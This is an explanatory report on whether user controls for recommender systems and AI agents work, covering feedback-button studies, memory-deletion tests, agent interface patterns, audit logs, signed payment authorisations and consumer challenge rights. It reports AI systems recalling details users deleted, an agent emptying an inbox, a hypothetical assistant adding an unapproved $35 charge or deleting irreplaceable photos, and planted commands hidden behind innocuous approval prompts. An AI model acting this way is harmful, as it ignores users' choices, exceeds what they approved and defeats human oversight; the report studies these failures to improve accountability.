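*Does This Button Work?* reports a test of this kind that Ricks and McCrosky ran on YouTube for the Mozilla Foundation. Fortune (2022) reported that YouTube was telling users at the time that they could influence recommendations by removing videos from their history or clearing it. Between December 2021 and June 2022, 22,722 volunteers shared nearly 568 million recommendations with the study.

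In the experiment described in Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to every YouTube video and randomly assigned them to one of five groups. In each of four groups, the button sent YouTube a different signal: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or "Remove from watch history". In the fifth group, it sent nothing. Everyone pressed the same button on videos they disliked, so the comparison separates the effect of the signal from differences in who gives feedback.

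Research assistants then judged about 40,000 pairs of a rejected video and a later recommendation. A recommendation counted as bad if it was too similar to the rejected video. According to Mozilla, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of bad recommendations, compared with 29% for removal from watch history, 12% for "Dislike" and 11% for "Not interested". "Dislike" and "Not interested" were therefore about as effective as the control in the example above.

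These percentages come from pairs that a model judged likely to be similar, so they are better for comparing the buttons than for estimating what a typical user saw. Mozilla estimated that only about 2.3% of all recommendations were bad in the group that sent no signal. If the best button's 43% reduction held across all recommendations, it would cut bad ones from about 23 per 1,000 to 13. Similarity is also an imperfect measure of what people don't want, since someone who rejects one list of frightening film scenes may enjoy another.

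"Don't recommend channel" can be checked more strictly because its label implies that the channel will not be recommended again. Mozilla found that videos from the rejected channel fell from about 0.4% of later recommendations to 0.1%, not to zero. It could not rule out that some users had gone back to the channel themselves, but thought this unlikely to explain every case.

A control's total effect also depends on how often people use it. Volunteers with the one-click button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 for those with only YouTube's own menus. The difference was statistically reliable only after Mozilla left out the people who gave the most feedback.

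The figures are now four years old, and tests with automated accounts have had better results. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), "Not interested" removed most of the unwanted recommendations from the homepages of simulated users. The researchers accept that Mozilla's experiment tells us more about real viewers, while simulated accounts give the tester more control. A program can press the button on every unwanted video, which few people do.

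### Cloned accounts on TikTok

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, found a way to give TikTok accounts the same viewing history. They recorded the data that the app sent to TikTok while one account watched videos, altered it to look as if it came from a new account, and resent it. The accounts given this history then received about as many cooking videos as the original, and far more than new accounts without it.

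In the first experiment, all the accounts had a history of watching cooking videos. When accounts kept watching them, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the next 200 videos. Skipping them reduced that share to 16%. Marking them "Not Interested" reduced it by 84%, to 4.75%, and left the feed statistically indistinguishable from an unpersonalised one. The "Not Interested" button had this effect even though the accounts watched each cooking video before rejecting it, which would normally signal interest. On a phone, however, users have to open the "Share" menu or hold a finger on the video to find the button.

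Kaplan and colleagues then ran 15 trials, five each on cooking, fitness and sports betting. The "Not Interested" button worked better than skipping videos in ten of the trials. They also tested what happened when an account that had been rejecting a topic began watching it again. Among accounts that had skipped the videos, the topic returned strongly in all five cooking trials, four fitness trials and two betting trials. Among accounts that had used the button, it did so in two cooking trials, two fitness trials and one betting trial.

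They call this a relapse, which seems right for someone who is trying to stop gambling and watches a few betting videos on a bad evening. But for someone who has started cooking again, the feed is working as it should. The system can't easily tell these users apart, and a button that offered "not for now" and "never again" would let them say which they mean.

The relapse results are less certain than they appear from the counts. Each result compares one account that changed its behaviour with one that did not, and the statistical test treats their 200 videos as independent. Kaplan and colleagues also point out that their accounts, unlike real users, did not like, share, comment or follow, and that a measurable change may still fall well short of what users expect.

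### Whether deleted memories are gone

An assistant's memory is the set of facts it keeps from one conversation to the next. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested deletion using two invented people with 83 personal details each. The details had unusual values, so a correct answer was unlikely to be a guess. In June and July 2026, the researchers gave the details to free accounts on five assistants. Some accounts received them in ordinary chat, and others in pasted documents containing phrases such as "remember this". The researchers then deleted the chats and stored memories, waited 48 hours, and asked about each detail directly.

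| Assistant | Correct answers after deletion, ordinary chat | Correct answers after deletion, pasted documents |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 26.7% | 28.3% |
| Copilot | 23.8% | 1.9% |
| Replika | 13.4% | 17.8% |
| Claude | 0.6% | 5.0% |
| Gemini | 0.0% | 7.9% |

When the chats had been deleted but the memories had not, ChatGPT answered 35.0% of the same questions correctly in the ordinary-chat accounts. Deleting everything therefore removed only about a quarter of what it could recall. It could still recall details such as a bowel disease and a history of drug use.

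Copilot's results vary so much between the columns that something other than its general deletion policy may have affected them. With only two invented people per condition, one deletion that failed or took longer than 48 hours could explain much of the variation. The study also had no comparison accounts that had never received the details. This matters little for a rare disease, which an assistant is unlikely to guess, but it could guess a relationship status without being told.

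*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that were given a secret code with matched agents that were not. The researchers gave the code to a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, let the system write a summary of its memory, and then deleted the original message. When asked once for the code, the model produced it in about two-thirds of cases, while the matched agents never did. The researchers had deliberately left the summary in place, so the result shows how deletion can fail, but not how often it fails this way in commercial products. When they also removed or rebuilt every summary that drew on the deleted message, the model stopped recovering the code.

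An assistant can stop repeating a fact without removing it from memory, as Ramesh (2026) points out in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, so its silence is weak evidence that the fact is gone. A good test therefore also checks whether the assistant still uses the fact. If a traveller told her assistant that tight connections make her anxious and later deleted this, the tester should ask it to rank flights and see whether it still avoids short connections. In Jarin and colleagues' tests with memory switched on, Replika revealed no health details when asked directly but revealed them every time a task called for them.

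Comparing three groups of accounts would largely show whether deleting a fact works: one group that keeps the fact, one that deletes it, and one that never had it. If the fact appears to affect 80%, 20% and 5% of their answers respectively, deletion has removed (80 − 20) ÷ (80 − 5) = 80% of its influence.

Users also have trouble finding what to delete. When the 83 details came from ordinary chats that had since been deleted, ChatGPT's memory page listed 33 of them, and questioning the assistant brought the total to 67. A traveller who used the page to decide what to remove would have seen only about half of what the assistant could reveal.

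### Why asking users is not enough

A company can't reliably tell whether a setting works by asking people whether they feel in control. Yan's participants felt in control under all three permission designs, even the least protective one. Users can also underestimate a setting's effect. Many of the people Mozilla surveyed believed YouTube's buttons did nothing, but the most effective button prevented 43% of bad recommendations.

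*The illusion of control* (Vaccaro et al., 2018) found that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it came with control settings, whether or not the settings worked. One setting, a "popularity" slider, shuffled the posts at random. When a setting didn't do what people expected, they often blamed themselves.

Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, repeated the experiment with 762 American adults, who browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds. Some had no setting, some had a working popularity slider and some had a fake one. The original study had found that a fake slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. This time the largest difference between any two groups was about 0.13 points. Follow-up experiments with regular Twitter users gave similarly small effects.

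One possible reason is that the original feed showed only ten posts at a time. Moving the slider brought up new posts, so even the fake version was useful. Psychologists have also had trouble finding the wider effect. In 17 experiments with 10,825 people, *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* found that having a choice rarely made people think a good outcome was more likely when it wasn't.

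Even with a smaller placebo effect, a company could not have used the questionnaire to find out which slider was broken. As far as Hsu and colleagues could measure, people who used the fake slider felt at least as much in control as people who used the working one. Only about three in ten participants touched their slider, which also shrinks any difference between the group averages.

The scale was not very reliable. It combined agreement with "I felt in control" and disagreement with "The feed was the result of forces I couldn't control", and answers to the two correlated at only 0.36. Hsu and colleagues suspect that people who left the slider alone took control to mean that they could change the feed, while people who used the slider took it to mean that they had changed the feed. A survey could ask about these two meanings separately, but it would still measure belief. Measuring belief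 is useful for learning whether people understand a setting and want to use it.

### Scoring assistants on support for users' choices

Some of what users need from an assistant depends on how it behaves, not on its settings. For example, asking a traveller what "nothing too expensive" means gives them a say that no settings menu offers. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure six such behaviours with 3,000 invented user messages, 500 for each. A language model scores each reply by deducting points from ten.

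| Behaviour | What the test message contains | Average score of 25 models |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | A request with crucial information missing | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | A decision based on an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | A factual paragraph with one false claim | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | A plea to make a major life decision for the user | 39.2% |
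| Encourage learning | A request for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | A proposal that the assistant become, say, a partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

The palindrome test is close to the tracking condition. If a user says she will pay more for a flight whose number is a palindrome, an assistant under her control should help her find one, even if the preference seems odd. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on this test, at 25.1%.

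The newest models in the study were GPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Grok 4, all since replaced. They asked for missing information far more often than their predecessors, scoring between 62% and 81%, while 12 older models scored under 10%. On social boundaries, however, the Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%, down from around 90% for the Claude 3.5 models.

Sturgeon and colleagues warn, for good reasons, against treating the scores as targets. An experienced user may prefer a sensible guess to a question, and some people want a companion. When 468 people marked a sample of the replies, they agreed only weakly with one another (0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement between the marking model and their average was higher (0.58). Each test also covers a single exchange, but people usually refine a request over several.

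A company could still use the test messages to check a setting by running them with "ask me before guessing" on and off and comparing the scores. It should also try unrelated settings, because one Claude 3.5 model asked far fewer questions after almost any addition to the message, including a limit on answer length.

### Articles 27 and 38 of the Digital Services Act

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act sets minimum rules on user choice for online platforms that use recommender systems, with an exemption for most small companies. Their terms and conditions must explain in plain language the system's main parameters and any options users have to change them. The explanation must include the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. If a platform offers several ways of ordering content, users must be able to switch between them at any time, directly from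 the part of the interface where the content is ordered.

Article 27 doesn't require a platform to offer more than one ordering, but Article 38 requires very large platforms and search engines to give each of their recommender systems at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling. Very large means having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to assess things such as a person's interests or behaviour. Showing posts from followed accounts in chronological order is one common way to comply.

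A user's choice is of little use if the product doesn't keep it. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop switching Dutch Facebook and Instagram users back to the profiled feed when they closed the app or moved to another section.

To test an option that turns profiling off, the tester sets up two accounts that follow the same people but have opposite viewing histories, then selects that option in both. If one account still gets many more posts about plane crashes than the other, viewing history is affecting the feed.

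Neither article requires an option to have a minimum effect. A "Not interested" button that prevented 11% of unwanted videos would seem to satisfy Article 27 if the terms described it properly. The articles also concern platforms that distribute content to the public, so they probably do not apply to an assistant that ranks flights for one traveller.

### Six interface patterns for agents

In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) propose regulating the interfaces of AI agents. They examined 22 systems and identified six patterns that a law could require.

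| Pattern | What it gives the user | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Visible thoughts, plans and actions | A record of the agent's steps, live or afterwards | The stated reasoning may not be what drove the action |
| Control transfer | A way to interrupt the agent or take over | Some actions are already under way |
| Watch mode | Direct supervision on sensitive sites, where the agent also captures less of the screen | A user who is present may not be paying attention |
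| Custom rules | A say in what the agent may do and when it must ask | Rules can be ambiguous, or written to disable safeguards |
| Inspectable and editable memory | A chance to correct or delete what the agent has stored | Developers can bury it in menus |
| Sandbox display | A sign that the agent works in an isolated space, and whether the isolation is holding | A poor measure of "health" gives false comfort |

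They mainly argue that interface elements depend on the underlying system. A company can't offer a working "delete" button for memory without building a memory that supports deletion, so a rule requiring the button also affects how the system is built. One precedent is the unsubscribe link that several countries require in marketing emails. They also argue that companies may drop useful features for convenience or under market pressure, even when users like them. OpenAI's move away from watch mode may be an example.

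The argument is weakest where a product can have a control that doesn't work. ChatGPT had a memory page and let users delete everything in it, but it still answered more than a quarter of the questions about deleted details. Feng, Kim and colleagues recognize part of this problem. They want AI safety institutes and independent evaluators to verify that a required pattern behaves as expected, and they recommend studying its effects on users to catch rules that backfire. But they did not test any of the six patterns on users, and a pattern's use in existing products is not evidence that it protects anyone.

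They would start with the patterns that companies have least reason to adopt voluntarily, and give sandbox health as an example because few products display it. That makes sense because it avoids regulating what the market already provides, but it also means starting where measurement is least developed, since they don't say which signs would show that a sandbox is failing. Editable memory might be a better first candidate, because an evaluator could already check it with three groups of accounts and an invented fact.

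## Keeping records and handling challenges

Tests with planted facts and matched accounts show how a control behaves in general, but a traveller who finds a wrong charge on her card statement needs to find out what happened in one particular purchase and to have it corrected. Both depend on what the product saved at the time.

### Two records of one purchase

Suppose the traveller approved fare A at $310, but her card statement shows $345. The assistant's log has one entry:

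> 2 February, 10:42 a.m. Flight purchase. User approved.

The company can point out that she approved, she can insist that the prompt showed $310, and neither can prove anything more. A complete record would look like this:

| What the record holds | Entry for this purchase |
|---|---|
| Her request | A flight to New York for the conference, "nothing too expensive" |
| Rules in force | At most $400 per flight, and ask before paying |
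| Data used | Conference dates from her calendar, home airport from the assistant's memory |
| Options dropped | 234 of 240 fares: 171 dearer copies of the same flights, 41 with two or more stops, 22 from other airports. Of the six left, fare B came second |
| What the prompt showed | A saved copy of the screen: fare A, $310, one stop |
| Her answer and its timing | "Buy", three seconds after the prompt appeared |
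| What the assistant then did | Left the airline's checked-bag box ticked, adding $35, and paid $345 |
| Software | Versions of the model, its instructions and the booking tool |

This record shows that the error happened after she clicked. The three seconds suggest that she barely read the prompt, but reading it would not have told her about the bag. She can also see that a nonstop fare came second, which she might not have thought to ask about.

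The saved copy of the screen is easy to leave out, but other records can't easily replace it. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, the displayed text was dangerous but the actual command was ordinary. A log of only the commands would have shown 910 people approving sensible requests.

The company also can't count on rerunning the purchase later. Fares change, companies replace their models, and a model may rank the same six fares differently on a second attempt. If someone asks the assistant a month later why it chose fare A, it will probably generate a plausible new explanation, which is not a record of the original choice. The product has to save the discarded options and the ranking during the purchase. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), part of the UK regulator's draft guidance on automated decisions, similarly advises organisations to use a system that can produce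 an audit trail of the key decision points, and to understand why the system did not prefer the alternatives.

### Privacy and custody

A year of such records would contain the traveller's movements, her spending, parts of her calendar and pictures of whatever was on the screen. The company can avoid storing some of this, for example by recording that the assistant entered a passport number but not the number itself. It can also delete the details once the time for disputes has passed. US law gives cardholders 60 days after a statement to dispute a billing error, so keeping the details for a few months would cover most purchases. The company should also keep the log separate from the assistant's memory. Otherwise the assistant could relearn from the log a fact that the traveller had deleted from memory.

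If the company alone holds the record, it holds the evidence in any dispute about its own conduct. One partial remedy is a tamper-evident log. Each entry *eₙ* carries a hash, a short code that software computes from the entry and from the previous hash:

*hₙ* = H(*hₙ₋₁*, *eₙ*)

A hash changes if anyone alters a single character, so editing the $345 entry would break every later link. The company could still rebuild the whole chain without detection unless somebody outside holds a recent hash. Emailing the latest hash to the traveller with each receipt would protect everything up to that point. But the chain proves only that nobody changed the entries afterwards, so it can't be used to detect an entry that was false from the start or an action the assistant never logged.

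Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, reports that the ICO asked companies about tamper-evident logs, agent identifiers, and session isolation, which keeps separate sessions from mixing. The questions come from a 37-page call for evidence published on 8 October 2026. Rijo notes that the document is not binding, but the answers will inform a statutory code.

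### Signed purchase authorisations

A payment involves several companies that may not trust one another, or the agent. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) gives each of them signed evidence of what the customer authorised. In the version that AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out, a purchase with the user present goes roughly as follows:

1. The merchant signs the checkout, which lists what it is selling and at what price.
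2. The agent passes the checkout to a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary predictable code with no language model involved.
3. The user approves, and this produces two signed authorisations, called mandates. One tells the merchant that the agent may buy this checkout, and the other tells the payment companies that it may pay for it. Both contain a hash of the merchant's signed checkout.
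4. The merchant and the payment processor check their mandates and return signed receipts, whether they accept or refuse.

According to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, which covers using AP2 with a companion shopping standard, the signature on the first mandate also covers the merchant's signature, so neither side can later swap in a different offer. If the traveller had authorised a $310 checkout this way, the airline would have had to reject a $345 one.

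The design also protects some privacy, because the payment mandate can identify the basket by its hash without listing the contents. Someone could try to guess the contents by hashing every likely basket, so the merchant's signature has to include a random element to prevent this.

AP2's documentation describes the signed checkout as "non-repudiable proof of what the user agreed to buy", meaning that the user can't credibly deny signing it. But the signature doesn't prove that she noticed or understood everything she approved. If Anthropic's testers had signed their answers, all 910 approvals of dangerous commands would have passed verification. If the $35 bag had already been in the checkout, in small type, the traveller's signature would have covered it and would now be evidence against her.

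The trusted surface does help, because an agent that has misread the order can't write the description she approves. AP2 relies on this screen for informed consent, but the specification can't guarantee that the screen is clear. A company would have to test that separately, for example by planting a wrong date. The signatures also don't record the 234 discarded fares, because AP2 covers the purchase and not the search.

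There is also some doubt about whose signature it is. A merchant may verify it using the user's own credential or a list of trusted agent providers. In the second case, the proof seems to be only as reliable as the provider's honesty and security.

If the user will be absent, she signs a set of limits in advance and the agent signs the purchase. The evidence then shows that the purchase fell within her limits, as both fare A and fare B would have under her $400 rule. AP2 recommends the shortest practical expiry date and forbids the agent to reuse an authorisation unless the previous attempt was refused. The ban on reuse would stop the assistant from buying three $390 flights on one authorisation. But AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, so the payment companies would be wise to check for reuse as well.

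The specification doesn't cover how long anyone must keep the mandates, how to retrieve them or how to settle a dispute. It lists the agent, the merchant and the various payment companies as parties that may be able to supply the mandates, but it doesn't list the user. A company that wants its users to be able to use this evidence should send them a readable copy with the receipt.

### A challenge that can change the result

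A record is of little use to the traveller unless somebody has to act on it. For the $35 bag, a working procedure would have five parts:

- **Notice.** The receipt shows that the assistant added a bag, and has a button for disputing it.
- **Reasons.** The company tells her that the airline's form had the box ticked and the assistant did not clear it.
- **A reviewer with power to change the result.** This person sees the full record, considers what she sends in, and can order a refund.
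- **A deadline.** The answer arrives while it can still help.
- **Correction and repair.** She gets her $35 back, and the company fixes the fault and refunds other customers whom the same version charged for bags.

Companies may be tempted to neglect that last step because most people who paid for an unwanted bag will not notice the charge. The software version in each record lets the company find them.

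Having a person review every small claim would be wasteful. If a reviewer costs $40 an hour and needs 15 minutes, each review costs $10, so it is usually cheaper to refund a $12 taxi fare automatically and review only customers who claim unusually often. Reviewers of larger claims can become inattentive, like anyone who approves things all day. To check for this, a company could add a few wrongly decided cases to the queue and count how many the reviewer overturns.

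### Rights in the UK and California

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added the UK's safeguards to the UK GDPR as Article 22C. When an organisation takes a significant decision about someone with no meaningful human involvement, it must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. The Act gives little more detail. For example, the explicit requirement that the human be able to change the result is in the ICO's draft guidance, not in the Act.

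The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA)'s *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) are more detailed. Businesses already using automated technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with these duties, according to the CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

| | UK: Article 22C and the ICO's draft guidance | California |
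|---|---|---|
| Notice | With each decision, including how to challenge it | Before the business uses the technology |
| Reasons | The factors behind this person's result, without being asked | The purpose, logic and outcome, on request, minus trade secrets |
| Human review | On request, by someone who can change the result | A right to opt out, which a business can replace with an appeal to someone who can overturn the decision |
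| Deadline | One month, or three for complex cases | 45 days, or 90 with an explanation |

In California, if a person took part in the decision but did too little to count as "human involvement", the business must explain what that person did. This lets consumers learn about nominal approval. But a business that used the technology on a consumer more than four times in a year may answer with a summary, which may not show what happened in a particular case.

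In the UK, the "red" job candidate can ask for a human to review her application. In California, an employer doesn't have to offer her an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the tool only to assess her ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawfully discriminating. She could still ask how the tool processed her information.

Both deadlines would be too long for many purchases, even if they applied. The traveller bought her ticket on 2 February for a flight on 9 March. A reply after 45 days would reach her on 19 March, ten days after the plane left. For consumer products, the deadline should depend on when the action becomes irreversible.

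The UK's old law banned most automated decisions of this kind, while the new one generally allows them and gives people a right to challenge them. The Public Law Project, in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee*, complained that the change removed an existing right and risked missing an opportunity to improve the safeguards. The details may still change, because regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the ICO to prepare a code on AI and automated decisions, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* (2026).

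### Consumer uses that fall outside

California's list of significant decisions covers financial services, housing, education, employment and healthcare. It does not include shopping, travel or social media feeds, and the definition expressly excludes advertising. According to the CPPA's summary of a March 2024 draft, the duties would also have covered extensive profiling, including profiling for behavioural advertising.

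The headings don't show exactly what the list covers. "Housing", for example, includes a sleeping place for temporary occupancy, so a rental site whose software rejects a guest because of her profile might have to offer her an opt-out or an appeal, though not if the room was taken or her payment failed. An assistant that leaves the same room out of its suggestions probably has not denied her housing.

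The UK has no fixed list of significant decisions, so whether a decision is significant can depend on the person it affects. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, gives the example of an automated freeze on a bank account, which matters far more to some customers than others. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* explains that an organisation should apply the safeguards to everyone unless it can confidently identify who is seriously affected. But feeds and ordinary fare suggestions usually won't count as significant, so the safeguards rarely apply to the products discussed here.

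Some related rights do apply to these products. A Californian can ask any business covered by the state's privacy law to correct inaccurate personal information, whether or not it led to a significant decision. If her assistant has wrongly recorded that she prefers to fly from Long Beach, she can have that corrected, and the business must make sure that later data from a broker doesn't overwrite the correction. If the business was not the source of the information and has no documents to support it, her word may be enough. The correction changes what the assistant does in future, but it doesn't get her a refund for a flight already booked.

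### Checks that don't wait for a complaint

A right to challenge helps only the people who use it. Suppose 18 of the 180 candidates the tool rated red deserved an interview, and one in ten of those 18 objects. Even if every objection succeeds, the employer corrects about two errors and needs other checks to find the remaining 16.

Outside audits have the best evidence behind them. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published error rates for face-analysis software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++. In a follow-up, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that all three companies had released new versions within seven months, and that errors on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of these women. The comparison is imperfect because nobody had measured those two companies beforehand,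 but it suggests that public testing led the named companies to improve their software.

Regulators can have a similar effect. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that ten developers changed their data practices, and quotes the ICO's Richard Nevinson as saying that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance". This is the regulator's own account of its success, and it concerns data protection, not approval prompts.

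Incident reports can lead to quick fixes. After Summer Yue publicly described her emptied inbox, OpenClaw expanded its list of stop commands to include phrases she had typed. Formal reporting depends on the company giving a complete account. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to the federal safety regulator left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's permits that month. Cruise recalled 950 cars and later paid a $1.5 million penalty over the reports. A regulator that receives incident reports therefore also needs access to the original record, which in this case included video.

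Publishing results lets customers and competitors react. Yiwei Dou and Yongoh Roh found that after the US consumer finance regulator opened its complaint database to the public, banks with more mortgage complaints in an area lost more mortgage applications there. The nearest example for approval steps is Anthropic's 13.6% catch rate, which the company published to explain a change it was already making. The figure is useful, but a company that chooses when to publish can withhold its worst figures.

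Complaint figures also give only a minimum count of errors. If an assistant makes a million purchases, 200 customers complain and the company upholds 120 complaints, there were at least 120 errors. Nobody can work out the actual total from the 60% of complaints upheld or from the rate of 120 per million purchases. The ICO sensibly treats frequent reversals as a warning that the system itself may have a fault.

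Users can also have a say before a product exists. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. That model showed less bias across nine social categories than one trained on the company's own principles, and did equally well on language and maths tests. The experiment did not cover approvals or purchases, where users might, for example, object to a ranking that leaves out the value of their time.

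### When checking becomes paperwork

Michael Power, an accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits tend to examine an organisation's system of controls instead of its work, and so reward tidy files. Plenty of evidence supports this worry. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers who use certain hiring algorithms to publish an independent bias audit. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 audits. Employers judge for themselves whether the law covers them, so a missing audit does not prove a violation. Enforcement was also weak. The city reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 possible ones at the same companies.

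British organisations also report more human oversight than the evidence supports. According to survey figures in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 84% of organisations that have adopted AI say they check its outputs, and 67% report significant checking. Yet when the ICO looked at recruitment, it often found no meaningful human involvement. A&O Shearman adds that employers applied safeguards inconsistently, and that some impact assessments were missing or did too little to address the risks they identified. Only 1% of UK businesses reported making automated decisions in 2024, but the true share may be higher. Many organisations describe their systems as "decision support", but the rules still apply if nobody is meaningfully involved.

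The objection is a good reason to audit results instead of documents. In advertising, the ICO similarly wants evidence from suppliers, not just labels or promises in contracts. For a shopping assistant, an auditor could pick 50 purchases at random and try to work out from the records what the user saw, which options the assistant dropped and what it bought. If all 50 attempts succeed, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of the records would fail (roughly 3 ÷ 50). The auditor could also open test accounts, arrange some wrong charges, complain about them, and measure how many the company refunds and how quickly. These results would be much harder to fake than a policy document, as long as the support staff can't tell the test accounts from real customers.

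## Deciding who is responsible for an approved action

A complete record can show that the traveller clicked "Buy" and what was on the screen when she did, but it doesn't settle who should pay if the purchase was a mistake. A company would naturally say that she approved it, so the loss is hers.

### The argument from approval

Set out in full, that answer has three premises:

1. The user understood what she was approving.
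2. She could have refused.
3. What happened is what she approved.

It concludes that she is responsible for the result. To see how far it goes, take three purchases and tasks that went wrong.

A traveller asks an AI assistant for a flight to her March conference, and the assistant proposes one in May. The approval prompt shows the date in large type, with the $310 price and the word "non-refundable", and she clicks "Buy".

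She approves a hotel room for one night at $180. The hotel charges $215, because the prompt left out a compulsory $35 resort fee.

A user has an AI assistant tidy twenty years of files on her laptop. It asks for 300 approvals in one afternoon, and the 212th allows it to permanently delete a folder called "Old phone 2", which held the only copies of some family photos.

The first premise fails for the May flight if she didn't notice the word "May", because then she did not understand what she was buying, however clear the prompt was. Anyone defending the argument needs a weaker premise, that she could have understood with ordinary care. That seems true of the flight, since the date was one short line and she had as long as she liked. It is false of the hotel, because careful reading would have told her nothing about the fee. With the photos, ordinary care would have been enough to understand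 any single prompt, and she could have opened the folder at prompt 212, but it would not have been enough for all 300 that afternoon. At eight seconds each, the prompts already took 40 minutes, and Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of dangerous commands after their first 50.

She would have lost almost nothing by refusing the flight. She could have refused the hotel room too, but she didn't know about the fee, so being able to refuse it was of little use. She could also have refused any of the deletions, or given up on the assistant and sorted the files herself. A company can't settle who is responsible by saying that nobody made her use the product, because that reasoning would make her responsible for everything the assistant does, including charging her the wrong amount.

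The third premise fails for the hotel, since she approved $180 and paid $215, but it holds for the flight. Whether it holds for the photos depends on how one describes the act. She approved deleting "Old phone 2", which the assistant did, but she did not approve destroying the only copies of her family photos. Philosophers have long noticed that a person can intend an act under one description but not another, as when Oedipus meant to marry Jocasta but not to marry his mother.

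So the argument works tolerably well for the flight, fails for the hotel, and is weak for the photos. Even for the flight, it shows only that the traveller is responsible, while the company wants to show that it isn't. The assistant proposed May although she had asked for March. Both she and the company can be responsible, just as two drivers can both be at fault for one crash, and dividing the bill between them takes a further argument about who did what.

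### Moral crumple zones

Skipping that further argument creates what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". The nearest human takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. This protects the system and its makers, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed whether the plant had sent the valve a signal to close, but the operators thought it showed that the valve had closed. They made the accident worse by cutting back the emergency water, and many early accounts blamed them. An approval prompt has the same flaw as that light if it describes the order the agent meant to place rather than the one in the checkout.

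The 2018 crash of an Uber test car in Arizona fits the pattern less neatly, because the operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. The car's software failed to recognise a woman crossing the road with a bicycle, and the car killed her. Uber had turned off the vehicle's factory-fitted emergency braking while the computer was driving and had cut the crew from two people to one. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. It is possible to think both that she did the job badly and that Uber had designed a job few people could do well for long.

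If users never bear any loss, they have less reason to be careful. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, most practitioners were more willing to grant permissions in an isolated environment, which is some evidence that people take less care when mistakes do little harm.

The rule for prompts gives a rough idea of how much of the loss a user has to bear before care is worth her while. In the earlier example of a 0.1% chance of losing $500, reading the prompt cost her 8 cents and saved her 30 cents on average at a 60% catch rate. Suppose the company refunds a share *r* of any loss. Reading then saves her only (1 − *r*) × 30 cents, and it remains worthwhile as long as:

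(1 − *r*) × 30 > 8, or *r* < 73%

A company could therefore refund up to about 73% of such losses without giving a sensible user a reason to stop reading. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, reading wasn't worth her time even with no refund, so making her bear the loss wouldn't make her more careful. The worry about carelessness is a good reason to make the traveller bear some of the cost of the May flight, but not to make the user bear some of the loss of the photos.

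Companies respond to incentives too, and one fix by the company helps every user. If an assistant makes a million such purchases a year, a 0.1% error rate costs $500,000 before anyone catches an error. Halving the rate saves $250,000, which no individual user could do by reading approval requests.

### When the seller runs the agent

Legal analysis starts with who is claiming against whom, rather than with the approval. The traveller has separate relationships with the seller, the company that makes her assistant, and her bank or card company, and her approval can count differently in each.

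The clearest rules cover AI agents that businesses use to deal with their own customers. Under *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, guidance that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority published on 9 March 2026, a business is responsible for its AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

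If the hotel's own agent wrote the summary, the hotel is responsible for the price in it, as it would be for a price quoted by an employee. When a receptionist quotes $180 and the guest agrees, the hotel can't add $35 and justify it by the guest's agreement. A US rule in force since May 2025 similarly requires businesses that display prices for short-term lodging to show the total, including compulsory fees.

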